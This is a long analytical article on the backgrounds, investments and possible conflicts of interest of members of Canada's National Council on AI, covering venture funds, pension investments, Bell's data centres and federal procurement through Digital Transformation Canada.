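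This complicates the government's target of 60 per cent business adoption, which would presumably count both a shop that uses AI to predict next week's sales and a manufacturer that has reorganised its entire supply chain around AI. Only the manufacturer has done what Agrawal thinks produces large gains, so Canada could reach 60 per cent and still have disappointing productivity. His work supports measuring what firms have changed as well as whether they use AI. It may also help explain why he proposed large "moonshot" projects to the AI Strategy Task Force, as Riehl reported.

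Agrawal's published views on regulation mostly concern its economic effects. In *Economic Policy for Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he, Gans and Goldfarb argued that too little privacy protection could discourage people from sharing their data, while too much could stop firms from using it to innovate. In *Do we want less automation?* (*Science*, 2023), they responded to economists who wanted AI developers to automate less, proposing that automation could reduce inequality in some cases by letting people without rare skills do work that used to require them. A council that spent all its time on the dangers Bengio warns about might neglect such questions about jobs, data and incomes, but Agrawal's views on them don't show what he thinks about losing control of AI.

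### Intrepid's fund and its backers

Agrawal also has long experience helping scientists start companies. In 2012 he founded Creative Destruction Lab at the University of Toronto's business school. In this non-profit programme, experienced entrepreneurs and investors meet young science-based companies every couple of months and set the companies' next goals.

Agrawal founded the investment firm Intrepid Growth Partners in 2023 with Mark Machin, who used to run the pension investor that council member John Graham now heads, and Mark Shulgan, a former executive at the Ontario pension fund OMERS. Riehl (2026) reports in *Intrepid Growth Partners secures $525-million USD final close for inaugural AI fund* that the firm finished raising its first fund, of US$525 million (about C$730 million), in September 2026. The firm invests up to US$50 million in each company and has invested in nine, including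 the Canadian firms StackAdapt (advertising technology), Blue J (software for tax research) and CoLab Software (tools for engineers).

More than 80 investors put money into the fund. Machin told the *Globe and Mail* that 45 per cent of the money came from Canada, 30 per cent from Asia and the Middle East, 15 per cent from Europe and 10 per cent from the United States. The Canadian backers include the banks CIBC and Scotiabank and the telecommunications company Telus. State-owned backers from abroad include Singapore's Temasek and the British Business Bank.

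Riehl also lists Export Development Canada (EDC) and the Business Development Bank of Canada (BDC), which are Crown corporations (companies owned by the federal government). Stanciuc (2026) lists them too, in *Intrepid Growth Partners closes $525m AI fund backed by state money*. There is no known record from either corporation confirming an investment, and no known figure for its size. The 45 per cent should not be treated as federal money, nor any federal share as a grant. Stanciuc notes that the Canadian government is not making a grant, and investors in a fund expect their money back with a profit.

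Evan Solomon, the AI minister, publicly endorsed the fund as a way to turn Canadian research into companies that grow worldwide. Carney named Agrawal to the council 18 days later, so Agrawal's seat cannot have led to the fund's backing or the minister's praise.

His financial interest in future decisions is clearer. Firms that manage such funds commonly charge investors about 2 per cent a year and keep about a fifth of the profits. On those terms, if a fund of this size doubled its money, its managers' share of the profits would be about US$105 million. Intrepid may have agreed different terms, but its founders should still earn more if Canadian AI companies become more valuable.

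Ottawa could affect that value in several ways. EDC has put more than $700 million into the AI sector (Hemmadi, 2026, *EDC brings its big balance sheet and contact book*). In November the government announced plans to merge EDC with BDC, the country's largest venture capital investor, and said it expects "greater risk tolerance" from corporations that finance businesses (BetaKit, 2026, *The feds plan to merge BDC and EDC*). Solomon has said that Ottawa is considering leading investment rounds in AI companies (Cole, 2026, *AI minister says Ottawa considering taking the lead on AI investment rounds*).

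The lead investor in a round usually negotiates the price of the shares. If a public investor agreed to a generous price for a company that Intrepid already partly owned, Intrepid's stake would be worth more on paper. Agrawal knows a lot about which companies deserve to grow, and the government would want his advice when choosing national champions, but it should also find out which of those companies are in his portfolio.

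### Pisano and Mila's budget

Pisano's expertise is in running organisations. She was chief talent officer at Cirque du Soleil, the Montreal circus company, before she took over managing Mila, where Larochelle leads the research. She can tell the council what it takes to hire AI scientists and keep them in Canada. In June she told BetaKit that Mila focuses on talent as the core of the AI ecosystem.

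Mila is funded by governments, companies and donors. The federal government has supported it since 2017 under successive versions of the national AI strategy, partly through CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation. CIFAR's AI chairs programme funds researchers at Mila and its two sister institutes, Amii in Edmonton and the Vector Institute in Toronto. Quebec is also an important funder and granted Mila $36 million in February 2026 (Mila, 2026).

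Before the new strategy, AI for All, appeared, the three institutes and CIFAR jointly asked for $434 million in federal funding to recruit and retain top researchers and to commercialise research, Hemmadi (2026) reports in *AI institutes pushed Ottawa for a $434M renewal of AI strategy*. In the strategy, the government promised about 70 more research chairs, $130 million for commercialising AI research and $50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, according to BetaKit's *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*. BetaKit put the commitments to the three institutes and the safety institute at over $200 million in total. The request and the promise don't cover quite the same organisations, but the institutes probably still have more funding to seek.

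Mila warmly welcomed the strategy and singled out its support for open-source projects, research chairs and companies founded by researchers. The praise may well be sincere, but it is weak evidence that the strategy is good, because an institute in Mila's position would have had good reasons to be polite about a weaker one too.

Mila has also launched the Venture Scientist Fund with Inovia Capital, a Montreal investment firm where council member Patrick Pichette used to be a partner. The fund aims to raise US$100 million and invest in at least 55 startups. In an interview for BetaKit's *Mila and Inovia launch venture fund*, Pisano described it as a direct response to Carney and Solomon's priorities. The institutes had earlier asked Solomon to help set up a $75 million fund for companies led by scientists, and suggested an existing federal programme that could pay for it, according to a letter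 obtained by The Logic. The Venture Scientist Fund will be a separate legal entity that Inovia helps to manage, but if the council discusses public money for startups, Pisano will still be advising on an area in which her institute has asked for federal help and launched a fund.

### The open-source task

Ottawa has also given Mila responsibility for work on open-source AI. By the day the council launched, BetaKit had reported that the institute was negotiating new federal funding as a result. No final agreement appears to have been announced, so the amount and conditions remain unclear.

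Developers of open-source AI publish the model, and ideally its code and information about its training data, so that anyone can run, inspect and change it. Developers of closed models sell access over the internet and keep the model on their own computers. Open models have a fairly clear attraction for Ottawa, because a Canadian hospital that depends on a closed American model could lose it if the company raised its price or the American government restricted its use. No foreign company could switch off the hospital's own copy of an open model on a computer in Canada.

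Mila is also working with Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox web browser, in this work. Mozilla is contributing an initial $1 million and the help of its engineers, according to BetaKit's *Mila teams up with Mozilla to build open-source AI tools*. Pisano argued in Mila's announcement that the next frontier in AI is trustworthiness as well as capability, and that open, trustworthy AI is "the higher bar", not a compromise on ambition.

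Openness makes some kinds of trust easier, because outsiders can check a model without relying on its maker's word, but it makes other problems worse. A developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, and a skilled user can often remove its safeguards, as Bengio's International AI Safety Report pointed out. These problems matter little for a small model that summarises medical notes in French, but much more for one that could help someone make a weapon. An agreement between Ottawa and Mila would ideally specify who decides whether a model is too dangerous to publish.

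Pisano has shown that she takes such dangers seriously. In March 2023 she signed an open letter, organised by the American non-profit Future of Life Institute, that called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a pause if the laboratories would not agree to one. Bengio signed it too. Pisano's signature makes it harder to class her simply as an advocate for more AI spending. The laboratories carried on, and today's leading models are far more capable than GPT-4.

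Pisano now has a practical reason to favour openness that she didn't have in 2023, because Mila may receive federal money to promote it. Bengio, who is still Mila's scientific adviser, could be best placed to tell her when a model should stay closed.

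## Jordan Jacobs, John Graham, Louis Vachon, Eric Lamarre and Michelle Zatlyn: investors and executives

Five council members come from finance and business. Jordan Jacobs's firm, Radical Ventures, helped finance Fidler's startup. John Graham invests Canadians' pension savings, Louis Vachon used to run the National Bank of Canada, and Eric Lamarre is a consultant at McKinsey. Michelle Zatlyn co-founded Cloudflare, an American company that helps websites run faster and fend off attacks. None of the five is known for work on AI safety or governance. They know how companies raise money, find customers and grow, and several have investments in, or legal duties to, companies that federal AI policy could help or hurt.

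### How Radical Ventures makes its money

Jacobs was an entrepreneur before he became an investor. He co-founded the Vector Institute and the AI startup Layer 6, which TD Bank bought in 2018, according to BetaKit's *Radical Ventures holds $650-million USD final close for new early-stage AI fund*. In 2017 he and three partners started Radical Ventures to pool their own technology investments, and in 2019 they raised its first fund from large institutions. By 2025 the firm managed more than US$2.5 billion.

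Radical's best-known Canadian investments are Cohere, which makes language models for businesses, and Waabi, the self-driving vehicle company. It also backs World Labs, a startup that builds world models. Including Waabi and Veeda, Radical has invested in at least three companies working on technology like Fidler's.

A venture capital firm mostly invests money that pension funds, banks and wealthy individuals commit to a fund for about ten years. It buys shares in young companies, hoping to sell them later for much more. The firm usually charges a fee of about 2 per cent a year, whether or not the investments do well. It also usually takes a fifth of the gains, but normally only after the investors have got their money back, often with a minimum return on top.

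In September 2026 Radical Ventures (2026) announced the first close of its Breakouts Fund, which it called the largest venture capital fund in Canadian history. The first investors to sign up committed more than US$1 billion, and Hemmadi puts the fund's target at US$4 billion. Radical plans to invest in about 12 fast-growing companies that might one day be worth a trillion dollars each, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Investor Outlook* (2026).

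On the usual terms, a US$4 billion fund would earn its managers US$80 million a year in fees, and about US$800 million more if it doubled its investors' money. Funds this large often charge less, and Radical's terms are not public. But the fees alone give Jacobs an interest in policies that don't obviously favour AI companies. If Ottawa persuaded pension funds to put more into Canadian venture capital, firms like Radical could raise bigger funds and collect fees on them for years, even if the investments did poorly.

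Jacobs argues that Canadian AI companies can't raise enough money in Canada during their most important years of growth. Almost all the funding for those years has come from American investors, according to *Radical Ventures Secured Over $1 Billion at First Close* (2026), an item on the hedge fund site HedgeCo. He also told BNN Bloomberg that Canada could buy its own companies' technology earlier and with more confidence.

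Ottawa was already helping Cohere, Radical's best-known investment, before the council existed. In December 2024 it promised Cohere up to $240 million towards computing power, and in August 2025 it signed an agreement to explore uses for the company's technology in the public service. If the council recommends that the government buy more Canadian AI, Cohere will be one of the first companies officials think of.

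### What CPP Investments owes its contributors

Graham, a chemist by training, has run CPP Investments since 2021. It invests for the Canada Pension Plan's more than 22 million contributors and beneficiaries, and had about $714 billion in net assets in March 2025. *Seeding the Future*, a CPP Investments article about its stake in Radical, puts the fund's assets in Canada at about $114 billion.

The Canada Pension Plan Investment Board Act, a federal law of 1997, requires CPP Investments to manage the money in the best interests of contributors and beneficiaries, and to seek the highest return it can get without undue risk of loss. The Act doesn't require it to develop the Canadian economy, whereas Quebec's large public pension manager, the Caisse, has to pursue both returns and the province's economic development. If a data centre in Alberta offered a poorer return than an equally risky one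 in Texas, Graham's duty would be to favour Texas.

Ministers can't direct the investments. Cabinet appoints the directors on the federal finance minister's recommendation, after the minister consults the provinces, but the directors choose the chief executive. Ottawa can't easily rewrite the mandate either, because changes to the Act need the agreement of two-thirds of the provinces, representing two-thirds of the population.

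Governments can still apply pressure. Carney wants to "catalyze" $1 trillion of new investment in Canada. In the months before his investment summit in September 2026, several big pension funds announced plans to invest billions more at home. The Canadian Shield Institute concluded in *Worth It* (2026) that the funds' leaders were taking signals from the mood in Ottawa, and found strikingly little detail in the pledges. McIntyre (2026) reported in *The Maple 8's Canadian pledges may do little for startups and scaleups* that venture capital investors were unsure how much of the money would reach startups.

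CPP Investments made the largest gesture of this kind with Brookfield, the Canadian asset manager that Carney chaired before he entered politics. On the last day of the summit, BNN Bloomberg's *CPP Investments and Brookfield launch $50B fund* (2026) reported that they had launched a $50 billion fund for large-scale investments in Canada. The partners call it the Maple Fund and say it will direct money to major national projects, according to Global News' *CPP Investments and Brookfield just launched a $50B Maple Fund*.

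Graham's seat could therefore expose him to influence as well as give him some. If the council discusses at length how much Canada needs sovereign data centres, he may find it harder to refuse to fund the next one. His legal duty protects him, because he can reply that the project has to earn a return. That might be the most useful thing he tells the council. If a patient investor with hundreds of billions of dollars won't fund a data centre, it probably needs a subsidy, and ministers should know that before they announce the project.

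CPP Investments has invested heavily in the data centres that AI runs on. In 2024 it joined the American investment firm Blackstone in buying AirTrunk, which operates data centres in Australia and Asia, and agreed with the data centre company Equinix and Singapore's sovereign wealth fund to build more in the United States. In 2025 it committed $225 million to a construction loan for a data centre in Cambridge, Ontario. The Ontario loan is more relevant to Graham's work on the council than the much larger holdings abroad, because Canadian policy will hardly affect what a data centre in Sydney earns.

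### Graham's stake in Jacobs's funds

CPP Investments has also invested in Radical's funds from the start. It put $50 million into the US$325 million fund of 2019 and has made several commitments since, reaching a total of US$280 million by 2025. The Logic's *Radical Ventures raises almost US$800M for growth fund* reports a total of US$204 million in August 2024, including US$75 million for the growth fund. Adding another US$75 million for the early-stage fund that BetaKit described gives US$279 million, consistent with the 2025 total.

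The HedgeCo item, which relies on BetaKit's reporting, also names CPP Investments as a backer of the new Breakouts Fund, along with other pension funds and banks. It doesn't list how much each committed.

This is not improper. The relationship began under Graham's predecessor, Mark Machin (now Agrawal's business partner), and backing a local firm that invested early in Cohere may well have served pensioners. But it makes one council member's organisation a client of another's, and both would gain if Radical's companies did well.

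It may also make their advice less varied. CPP Investments describes Radical as a "trusted thought partner" that gives it insight into new technologies and the AI market. Some of what Graham tells the council about where AI is heading may therefore come from Jacobs's firm, and the government could mistake agreement between the two men for independent opinions.

### Who gains from a federal contract

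Suppose Ottawa signs a contract with a Canadian AI startup, and investors then value the company at $100 million more. A venture capital fund owns 8 per cent of it. The fund's managers keep 20 per cent of gains, and a national pension fund with 22 million members supplied a tenth of the money that outside investors put in. These figures are invented, but CPP Investments did supply about 9 to 12 per cent of each of Radical's growth and early-stage funds.

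| Who gains | How much |
|---|---|
| All the startup's shareholders | $100 million |
| The venture fund, with 8 per cent | $8 million |
| The fund's managers, with 20 per cent of its gain | up to $1.6 million |
| The fund's outside investors | at least $6.4 million |
| The pension fund, with a tenth of that | about $640,000 |
| Each of the pension fund's members | about 3 cents |

The managers could get less than $1.6 million, or nothing. The fund pays them when it sells its shares, perhaps years later, and the startup may have failed by then. Losses on other companies could also leave the fund with no overall gain to share. In a real firm, several partners would divide the money.

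Even if the software turned out to be useless to the department that bought it, the fund could have sold its shares at the higher price before anyone noticed.

The pension fund's $640,000 belongs to its members and is less than a millionth of assets the size of CPP Investments'. If the fund had owned the 8 per cent directly, all $8 million would have gone to the members. Part of Graham's pay depends on CPP Investments' performance, but no single startup could change his pay much. Jacobs has a far stronger personal reason to care about one contract. Graham's interest becomes substantial only when policy affects investments in the billions, such as data centres or the power stations that supply them.

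### Vachon, the chair of Bell's parent company

News reports on the council described Vachon as the former head of the National Bank, which he ran from 2007 to 2021. He currently chairs BCE, the parent company of Bell Canada, one of the country's largest telecommunications companies. That job is more relevant to AI policy than his former one.

In the newsletter post *Canada: They Put the Foxes on the AI Council and Called It Independent*, Coleman (2026) wrote that critics tie Vachon to BCE, and company documents confirm the tie. BCE's *Notice of 2026 Annual General Shareholder Meeting and Management Proxy Circular* (2026) lists him as a director since 2022 and as an operating partner at J.C. Flowers, an American investment firm specialising in financial companies. It also lists a seat on one other public company's board. In October 2025, BNN Bloomberg (2025) reported that BCE planned to make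 him chair after its annual meeting in May 2026, and a later BCE release quotes him as chair of both BCE and Bell Canada.

Bell wants to be a large supplier of sovereign AI infrastructure. In May 2025 it announced Bell AI Fabric, a network of AI data centres starting in British Columbia, and two months later it agreed with Cohere to sell AI services to governments and businesses that want to keep their data in Canada. A federal order for Cohere's software running in Bell's data centres would benefit a company that Vachon chairs and one that Jacobs's firm partly owns.

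Coleman also writes that BCE is building a data centre in Saskatchewan. The project may be less advanced than that, since Digital Journal, a Canadian news site, reported in a September 2026 headline that Bell's AI expansion in the province was based on a memorandum. Companies often sign a memorandum before committing money. If Bell is still deciding, federal policy on electricity, taxes or government purchases could matter more to it than if the data centre were already half built.

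BCE classes every member of its board except the chief executive as an independent director, including Vachon. On a company board, this means independent of the managers. He still has a duty to act in BCE's best interests, and the company has a share ownership guideline for its directors, so he has reason to want the share price to rise. Carney's office also promised "independent" advice from the council, but as BCE's chair, Vachon can offer only limited independence on data centres.

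Vachon, Bell's chair, could help the company without recommending anything that favours it. Telus, Bell's main rival in western Canada, has also opened what it calls a sovereign AI factory, in Rimouski, Quebec. If the council discusses where Ottawa wants computing capacity and how it might pay for it, Vachon will hear this before Telus does. He would be wrong to pass it on, but he would still know it when Bell's board next discussed where to build.

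His knowledge is still valuable. Banks were among the first large Canadian users of machine learning, in areas such as fraud detection and lending, and a former chief executive knows what persuades a cautious, heavily regulated company to trust a new system. He can also explain what a lender would want to know before financing a data centre that might be half empty in five years. There is no known record of his views on how Ottawa should regulate AI.

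### Lamarre and the business of adoption

Lamarre spent much of his career at McKinsey helping large companies adopt digital technology. In *Rewired* (2023), he, Kate Smaje and Rodney Zemmel argued that companies get little from scattered experiments with AI. They advised companies to pick a few important parts of the business, such as cargo handling at an airline, and rebuild each with its own team, data and software. Managers also tend to underestimate the cost of getting employees to use a new tool, so *Rewired* recommends budgeting at least as much for that as for building the tool.

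This resembles Agrawal's argument about redesigning whole systems but is more useful for drawing up a budget. It also suggests the government's target of 60 per cent business adoption will be expensive. A programme that only helped firms buy AI software would cover perhaps half the bill, and the firms might stop using the software once the money ran out.

McKinsey sells the advice that companies and governments would need if they followed this reasoning. Coleman's claim that the firm has collected hundreds of millions of dollars from Canadian government contracts is roughly right. In 2024 Canada's auditor general, Karen Hogan, reported that federal organisations had awarded McKinsey 97 contracts worth $209 million between 2011 and early 2023, and that they had often disregarded procurement rules. It is unclear how much Lamarre would gain from new contracts, because an adviser doesn't necessarily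 share in the profits as a partner does. Riehl and other reporters described him only as an adviser to the firm, so the government would have to clarify what he stands to gain.

### Zatlyn and the meaning of sovereignty

Zatlyn grew up in Saskatchewan and studied at McGill University in Montreal before Harvard Business School, where she and Matthew Prince developed the idea for Cloudflare. They launched the company in California with Lee Holloway, and it went public on the New York Stock Exchange in 2019. Cloudflare's filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission have long listed Zatlyn as an executive, a director and a holder of founders' shares, which carry ten votes each.

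Cloudflare passes its customers' web traffic through computers it runs in hundreds of cities, which lets it block attacks and deliver pages from close to the reader. It also rents out computing power to run AI models, and since 2025 it has let website owners charge AI companies that want to copy their pages. Zatlyn therefore knows a lot about cyberattacks and the conflict between AI developers and publishers, among other subjects that matter to the council and that no other member works on commercially.

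The usual complaint about national champions doesn't fit Zatlyn's interests, because Cloudflare is American. Sovereign AI infrastructure has to be under a country's own law, and American law can require American companies to hand over data even if they store it abroad. Cloudflare would lose business to firms like Bell if Ottawa bought only from companies beyond the reach of foreign courts, but it could compete if Ottawa required only that the data stay in Canada under strong encryption.

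Zatlyn has a financial reason to prefer the looser definition and Vachon has one to prefer the stricter, though each could also make a respectable case for their preference. A strict definition protects Canada if relations with Washington get worse, while a loose one gives Canadian hospitals and small businesses cheaper and often better security. Having two members with opposite interests may help the council, because they can test each other's arguments, provided everyone in the room knows what those interests are.

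### Why Canadian companies sell early or leave

Such members are useful mainly because Canada's AI problem is partly commercial, and they have dealt with that side of it as investors and executives. A scientist who can explain how a model works may not know why the company that built it moved to San Francisco.

Part of the explanation is the small size of Canadian venture funds. When Radical raised its first institutional fund, the average Canadian fund had US$111 million, according to CPP Investments. Many funds limit their risk by putting no more than a tenth of their money into any one company, which would be about US$11 million for a fund of that size. Waabi raised US$750 million in one round, which would have taken about 68 such funds investing the maximum. A growing company that needs this much money goes to American investors, who may want it near them, or sells itself to a larger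 company that can cover its costs.

Funds also have to sell their shares before they close. An investor in year eight of a ten-year fund may push for a quick sale even if the founders would rather keep going. A government that wanted to keep companies Canadian might therefore do more good by helping new investors buy out the old ones than by offering startups another grant. Jacobs understands this well, and Graham runs one of the few Canadian organisations large enough to buy these stakes and able to hold them for decades.

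Zatlyn can speak for people who left Canada. California gave Cloudflare access to experienced employees and many potential customers, and more Canadian venture capital would have provided only some of those advantages. Jacobs built Layer 6 in Toronto and sold it while it was still young, but the buyer was a Canadian bank.

Canadian technology businesses do face a shortage of growth capital, but those who describe it most forcefully are often those who would be paid to relieve it. Didymus (2026), in *Radical Ventures lands $1bn-plus first close for late-stage AI fund*, presents the new fund as an answer to this shortage. Jacobs told BNN Bloomberg, however, that it would back companies in Silicon Valley, London and New York as well as in Canada. That makes sense for his investors, who want the best returns available, but it means that Canadian pension money could pass through a Toronto firm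 to companies in California. A policy that helped Radical raise more of that money wouldn't necessarily create a national champion.

The fund's first close also complicates the case for government help. Canadian pension funds and banks were among the investors that committed over US$1 billion before the council was appointed. Either the shortage was already easing, or it mainly affects companies and fund managers less well known than Radical's. The council could find out which is true by inviting some of them to speak.

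### Advising on one's own holdings

Coleman objects that everyone on the council except Bengio sells, funds or expands AI. Coleman dismisses Hadfield's regulatory markets as companies hiring their own inspectors, which leaves out the government audits her scheme depends on. Coleman also treats quite different interests as the same. The objection fits Jacobs and Vachon best, because decisions about government purchases or data centres, both within the council's mandate, could benefit companies in which they have a direct stake. Graham's gains would go mostly to pensioners, many of whom are also the taxpayers funding the policy.

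The more common danger is probably that advisers sincerely recommend policies that would also profit them. Someone who has spent ten years investing in AI companies is likely to believe that Canada needs more of them. He will have good examples, and he won't feel that he is lobbying. Disclosure helps because ministers can see when to ask for a second opinion from somebody with nothing at stake.

Canadian company law deals with a similar problem by normally requiring directors to disclose a material interest in a contract the board is considering and to stay out of the vote. Vachon and Graham have worked under such rules for years. The council makes recommendations and has no known voting procedure, so it would need to adapt them, perhaps by having members leave the room when it discusses a company they own or run.

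Carney himself is under a stricter arrangement. Because of his past at Brookfield, his chief of staff and the country's top public servant keep him out of matters that might particularly benefit the company. This screen is based on the federal Conflict of Interest Act, which covers ministers, their advisers and many cabinet appointees. No public document shows whether the Act covers the members of the National Council.

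Even if it does, it might not cover much of what they discuss. The Act doesn't count an interest in a decision "of general application", or one that affects someone only as a member of a broad class of people. A contract for Cohere would be specific enough to raise a conflict for Jacobs. A tax credit for every company that builds an AI data centre in Canada might raise none for Vachon, although Bell could be one of the largest claimants.

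## Thomas Pitfield, Jody Thomas and Patrick Pichette: the members from government

Three council members come from government, but only Patrick Pichette runs part of it today. Thomas Pitfield worked for Carney as a political aide and now sits in the Senate. Jody Thomas is a retired public servant who advised Carney's predecessor, Justin Trudeau, on national security. Pichette spent most of his career in business before he took charge of Digital Transformation Canada in September 2026. His agency buys technology for the government, so it could become a customer of companies that other members own or run.

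### Pitfield, from campaign data to the Senate

BNN Bloomberg reported that Pitfield was Carney's principal secretary, a senior political adviser in the Prime Minister's Office, before he became a senator. Carney took office in March 2025, so Pitfield held the post for at most about a year and a half before the council's launch.

Pitfield made his name in political data. His Montreal firm, Data Sciences, worked on the Liberal Party's digital campaigns in 2015, 2019 and 2021. A modern party starts with the list of voters that Elections Canada supplies, adds what its volunteers hear on doorsteps, and estimates how likely each person is to support it. It then uses those estimates to decide whom to visit. If a visit makes anyone 5 percentage points more likely to vote, a party that visits 1,000 people who each have a 90 per cent chance of supporting it gains 45 votes, while its opponents gain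 5. If the chance is only 55 per cent, the party gains about 28 votes and its opponents about 22. The party's net gain is 40 votes in the first case and about 5 in the second, so better estimates can help it far more than extra visits.

This experience is useful for one part of the council's mandate, protecting Canadian democracy. Pitfield knows what a campaign can do with personal data, which helps him understand what it might do with an AI system that writes a different message for every voter. But he also has a political interest in how this data is regulated. Canada's private-sector privacy law generally doesn't cover federal parties, and if the council recommended extending it to their voter files, that change would burden the party he used to work for.

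Pitfield's closeness to Carney probably helps the other members more than it helps Carney, since Carney could presumably call him anyway. He can explain things a scientist may not know, such as which decisions need cabinet approval, or why a sensible proposal fails when two departments each expect the other to pay for it. But he may be slow to tell the council that a policy he helped Carney design isn't working. The other members could also start asking him what the prime minister wants to hear, which would make their advice less independent even if no one asked them to change it.

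Pitfield's Senate seat gives him some protection, because senators can stay until they are 75 and a prime minister can't dismiss them. He is also the only member of the council who votes on legislation. If Parliament takes up a bill the council has discussed, he will be able to vote on it, subject to the Senate's ethics code.

### Thomas and the security side of AI

Jody Thomas was national security and intelligence adviser to the prime minister from January 2022 to January 2024. Before that, she ran the Coast Guard and then served as deputy minister of national defence, the department's top public servant. She has worked at senior levels of the federal government but has no comparable history in Carney's political office.

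The adviser works in the Privy Council Office, as does the council's support team. Others have held the post since Thomas. The adviser briefs the prime minister on intelligence and coordinates the departments and agencies that deal with threats, but doesn't command the spies or the police. For example, if the cyber agency finds that hackers have broken into a power company, the adviser makes sure that the prime minister knows, that the energy and public safety departments are working from the same facts, and that someone puts a decision before cabinet.

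Several AI questions reach that office because they cross departmental lines in the same way. A foreign government might use AI to find flaws in Canadian networks, or steal a model from a Canadian laboratory. A fake video of a party leader might appear three days before an election. The adviser is one of five senior public servants who decide during a federal campaign whether interference is serious enough to warn the public. They would have to weigh the harm of the video against the harm of officials appearing to take sides. Thomas prepared for that decision but never had to make it, because no general election fell during her two years as adviser.

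Jody Thomas made her best-known public argument about security in November 2022, when she testified at the inquiry into Trudeau's use of the Emergencies Act against the protesters who had occupied central Ottawa. The Act takes its definition of a security threat from a 1984 law on the intelligence service, which focuses on spying, sabotage, foreign influence and political violence. Thomas thought this definition was out of date and didn't reflect the range of threats the country faced.

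That view would probably make her sympathetic to sovereign AI infrastructure. A foreign company could harm a hospital by cutting off its AI service, without committing espionage or sabotage. The objection to a broad definition is that it also gives the government more room to act without the usual checks. A Federal Court judge ruled in January 2024 that the government had not met the legal threshold for using the Emergencies Act.

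The same problem arises in procurement. Trade agreements normally require Ottawa to let foreign companies compete for large contracts, but they include an exception for national security. The government used that exception in 2012 for federal email, networks and data centres. If the council treats more AI systems as security matters, ministers will find it easier to reserve contracts for Canadian suppliers, including companies in which other council members have a stake. Thomas is well placed to say whether a security argument is real or a convenient way to avoid competition.

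Thomas's knowledge of particular threats is less current. AI systems have become far more capable since she left, and the latest intelligence goes to whoever holds the post now. The council would also need to hear from that person if it wanted current information about threats as well as Thomas's judgement and experience.

### What Digital Transformation Canada controls

Pichette was Google's chief financial officer from 2008 to 2015 and had earlier worked at Bell Canada and McKinsey, according to *Prime Minister Carney launches Digital Transformation Canada* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026). He later became a partner at Inovia.

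The agency reports to Joël Lightbound, the minister responsible for government transformation and procurement. It combines Shared Services Canada, the federal IT department, with the Canadian Digital Service, a team that builds online services, and parts of two other departments. It has three priorities:

- building systems that many departments can share
- giving public servants better tools
- using federal purchases to help Canadian technology companies test their products and grow

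Most of the agency's size comes from Shared Services Canada, which planned to spend about $2.36 billion in 2026–27 and employ the equivalent of 8,796 full-time staff. *Ministerial Transition 2025*, Shared Services Canada's briefing for its new minister, called it one of the largest buyers of information technology in North America.

Its customers also can't easily leave. Shared Services Canada's *Order-in-council* describes a 2015 cabinet order that required 41 small departments and agencies to use it for certain services, covering email, networks, data centres and equipment such as laptops. A supplier that wins a contract for one of these shared services can therefore reach dozens of organisations at once, while one that loses may have few other ways to sell to them.

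Pringle (2026) reports in *Feds to spend $1 billion on digital transformation of public service* that the November budget added $1 billion over five years for a Government Transformation Fund, and that the government plans to introduce a Digital Transformation Canada Act. Spread evenly, the fund comes to $200 million a year, less than a tenth of what Shared Services Canada already planned to spend. How Pichette uses the existing budget may matter more to Canadian companies than the new money.

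It is too early to know how much of either they will get. Osborne (2026) points out in *Did the budget forget the internet… again?* that the government has given no details of the projects the fund will support. She thinks the fund would strengthen Canada's digital sovereignty if it paid for systems the government developed in-house with Canadian providers. The fund could also pay for American software, which might improve services just as much but would do little for national champions.

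The agency also may not be able to change how departments work. *Implementing AI in Government* (Governance Matters, 2026) welcomes the decision to put digital policy and money in one place. *I hoped the system would have had more capacity for institutional reform* (Boots, 2026) is more wary. Boots worked at the Canadian Digital Service, which also started with high hopes of changing how Ottawa delivers services, and writes that those hopes were not met. He quotes Mike Bracken, who ran the British equivalent and found that reformers had to win the same arguments again whenever ministers and senior officials changed. A seat on the prime minister's council might help Pichette with this problem, because departments that resist him will know that Carney is following the work.

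### A buyer at the table with possible sellers

AI for All commits Ottawa to acting as an "anchor customer" for Canadian AI companies, a large early buyer whose orders help a company win others. A federal contract gives a startup income to show investors and proof that its product works in a demanding organisation. So far the government has bought little from the best-known of these companies. *Ottawa taps Patrick Pichette to lead new digital transformation agency* (Hemmadi, 2026) mentions only small purchases from Cohere and from Ada, a Toronto company that automates customer service.

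Pichette will discuss this plan with people who have ties to possible suppliers: Jacobs to Cohere, Vachon to Bell, Zatlyn to Cloudflare, Lamarre to McKinsey, and Agrawal to the software companies in his fund.

If the government bought an AI assistant for 200,000 public servants at a hypothetical $10 a month each, the contract would be worth $24 million a year. Long before the agency invites bids, someone has to decide what the assistant must do. A strict definition of sovereignty would suit Bell and exclude Cloudflare. Requiring one supplier to serve every department might force a small company to drop out. These are reasonable questions for the council, and the answers could largely decide the competition before bidding starts.

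Council members would also learn of a planned purchase before their competitors, just as Vachon would hear about data centre plans before Telus. Governments often deal with this by publishing a request for information, which describes a need and lets any company comment. Pichette could publish one before discussing a purchase with the council, so that members and their competitors had the same information.

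Keeping Pichette away from sellers altogether would also be a mistake. Startups have long complained that federal procurement is too onerous, as Hemmadi notes, and officials who never talk to companies may write unnecessary requirements that no small firm can meet. People who have built or financed such firms can tell him which requirements to drop. But the startups that most need this help are those that know no one on the council, and he will have to find them elsewhere.

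The agency's planned fellowships raise a smaller version of the same problem. They will bring business specialists into government for short assignments, partly to help officials assess and buy technology. Pringle reports that the budget gives the programme $17.6 million over five years, while Osborne reports $21.8 million. An engineer on leave from an AI company could improve a badly written government contract, then return to an employer that hopes to win the next one.

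### Pichette's ties to Cohere

Pichette led Inovia's investment in the AI vendor Cohere, sat on its board from 2025 until September 2026, and urged Ottawa to make the company a national champion when he advised the AI Strategy Task Force. On October 29, eight weeks after his appointment to the council, the government agreed to invest up to $1.6 billion in Cohere, in a financing round that valued it at $35.7 billion (McIntyre, 2026, *AI company Cohere valued at $35.7B as Canada’s government takes a stake*). Inovia also invested in the round.

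Members of Parliament questioned Pichette about this on November 19. He told them he had left Cohere's board when he took the government job and had not been in contact with the company since, according to *MPs grill Patrick Pichette over his ties to Cohere* (McIntyre, 2026). He knew before accepting the job that Cohere and the government were discussing an investment, but said he had no part in Inovia's decision to invest more. The agency's new chief operating officer will handle decisions that involve Cohere.

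He also said he had taken the job for $1 a year and would give a government stipend to charity, as The Canadian Press' *Canada's 'digital transformation' chief took job for $1 a year* (2026) reports. That makes it unlikely that he came for the pay, but it doesn't address the real issue, which is his investments. He has resigned from Inovia but remains what he called a "passive shareholder", and he is working with the federal ethics commissioner to put his holdings in a blind trust.

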